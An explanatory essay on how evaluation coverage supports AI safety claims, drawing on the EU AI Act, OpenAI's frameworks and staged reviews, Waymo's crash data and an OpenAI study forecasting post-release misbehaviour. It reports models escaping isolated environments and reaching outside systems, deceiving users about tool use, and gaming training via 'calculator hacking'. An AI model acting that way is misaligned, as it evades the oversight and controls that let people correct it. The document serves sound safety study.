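A general-purpose language model has no operational design domain as narrow as a motorway, and the rules for such models require evaluations without defining what would count as complete. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, adds detail on evaluations and on when outside evaluators must take part, but neither the code nor the Act sets a coverage percentage.

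OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Act and with a California law on catastrophic risks from frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The company's risk assessments draw on model evaluations, outside research and monitoring after release.

Developers' own frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards even during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model gained access to external systems during a cybersecurity test.

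When testers check a model against a capability threshold, one convincing success is enough to show that it can do something dangerous, however few tasks they tried. Coverage matters when they find nothing, because they may have missed the right task or the right way of asking. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that developers commonly intend to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. This serves a similar purpose to a coverage requirement, but it concerns how hard testers try, and there is no agreed figure for how much effort is enough.

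OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

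The company described its wider process that November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model passes through research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The evidence changes with each stage:

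| Stage | Main protection | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape the isolated environment |
| Use by staff | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | The model faces recorded programming tasks and tests of whether it evades restrictions |
| Public release | Alignment, filters and later investigation | Automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

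The published descriptions of these reviews give no coverage figure that a model must reach. OpenAI relies instead on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. On 20 September 2026, for example, a research model working on a search task exploited a flaw in its environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed, but monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, although it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

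A coverage figure could support only part of a safety case for a model like this. Suppose a developer claims that an agent will not send confidential files to outsiders. The developer needs evidence that the tests included the important ways of sending files, that the judge recognised every violation, that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the observed failure rate is low enough. Covering every listed way of sending files would help establish only the first of these.

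Outside evaluators can challenge a developer's choice of tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, and rules for resolving disputes and publishing findings. The company and the evaluator agree on the scope of each assessment, so coverage still depends partly on what they choose to include.

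Breadth of testing affects how outsiders grade AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broader evaluation suite and its work with a range of external testers. Breadth is a reasonable sign of effort, but treating it as a sign of safer models would require evidence that companies with broader suites later have fewer incidents.

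### Miles driven and crashes avoided

Driverless cars offer the best public record of how a learned system performs in use. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, it would need to drive

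n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. This is the 3/n bound from the section on theory, with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Even a car that is safer than human drivers will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. If one death occurred during the trial, the same standard would require about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require data from about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. Reported injuries were far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury could show that a car matches that rate.

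Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
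| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be chance. The figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about three. So small a count makes the size of the reduction uncertain, but if the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not complete the demonstration Kalra and Paddock described. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths on average over that distance, with about a 5% chance of none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. The national rate also includes motorways and rural roads, but Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

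The comparison with human drivers has other limits. Waymo adjusted the human crash rates for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. It also raised the human injury figures to allow for crashes unreported to the police. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the result shows an improvement on current traffic rather than on a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company adds that none of its current cities gets appreciable snow. Its record is therefore good evidence about driving in those conditions, but weak for a mountain road in winter.

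An average also may not show differences between situations. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. This reduction may be smaller partly because other drivers run into Waymo's cars, which Waymo can do less to prevent.

Waymo uses its own safety framework and a safety case to decide whether a new software version is ready, and presents the crash data as a later check on that process. Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions because separating them would make each comparison less certain. The published crash data do not include scenario-coverage figures for each version, so outsiders cannot use them to find out whether versions with better scenario coverage crashed less.

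In one published test on selected scenarios, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can handle those situations, at least in simulation, but not whether it would cause new kinds of crash, because a collection of human drivers' crashes does not contain them.

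### Comparing tests before release with failures afterwards

No published study appears to have compared the coverage of a learned system's tests before release with its incidents afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) comes closest. It checked whether tests of language models predicted how often the models later misbehaved.

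The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed information that identified the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. After releasing the model, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

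The researchers compared this method with a more traditional suite of "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Where both methods applied, the simulated conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. These percentages could come from as few as 13 cases, so the exact difference is uncertain.

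The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than those from the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of misbehaviour. But assuming that rates were the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall, because many had barely changed. The simulation also underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

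Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not respond as they would in use. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This finding is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

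A better simulation would not fix the grader's errors. If the grader missed half of all deception both before and after release, the forecast could match the later measurement even though both were half the true rate. The study also excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, where some of the most serious failures might occur.

Williams and colleagues argue that with representative conversations, coverage becomes largely a matter of collecting enough of them and noticing the failures. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of conversations, which is also the 3/n bound for 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of that size, so developers still need deliberately difficult tests for rare disasters.

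The study did not vary coverage, but its challenging prompts covered 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and did little better than chance even on those. Including a kind of failure in a test suite was not enough to predict how its rate would change after release, and the way the researchers chose the conversations mattered more.
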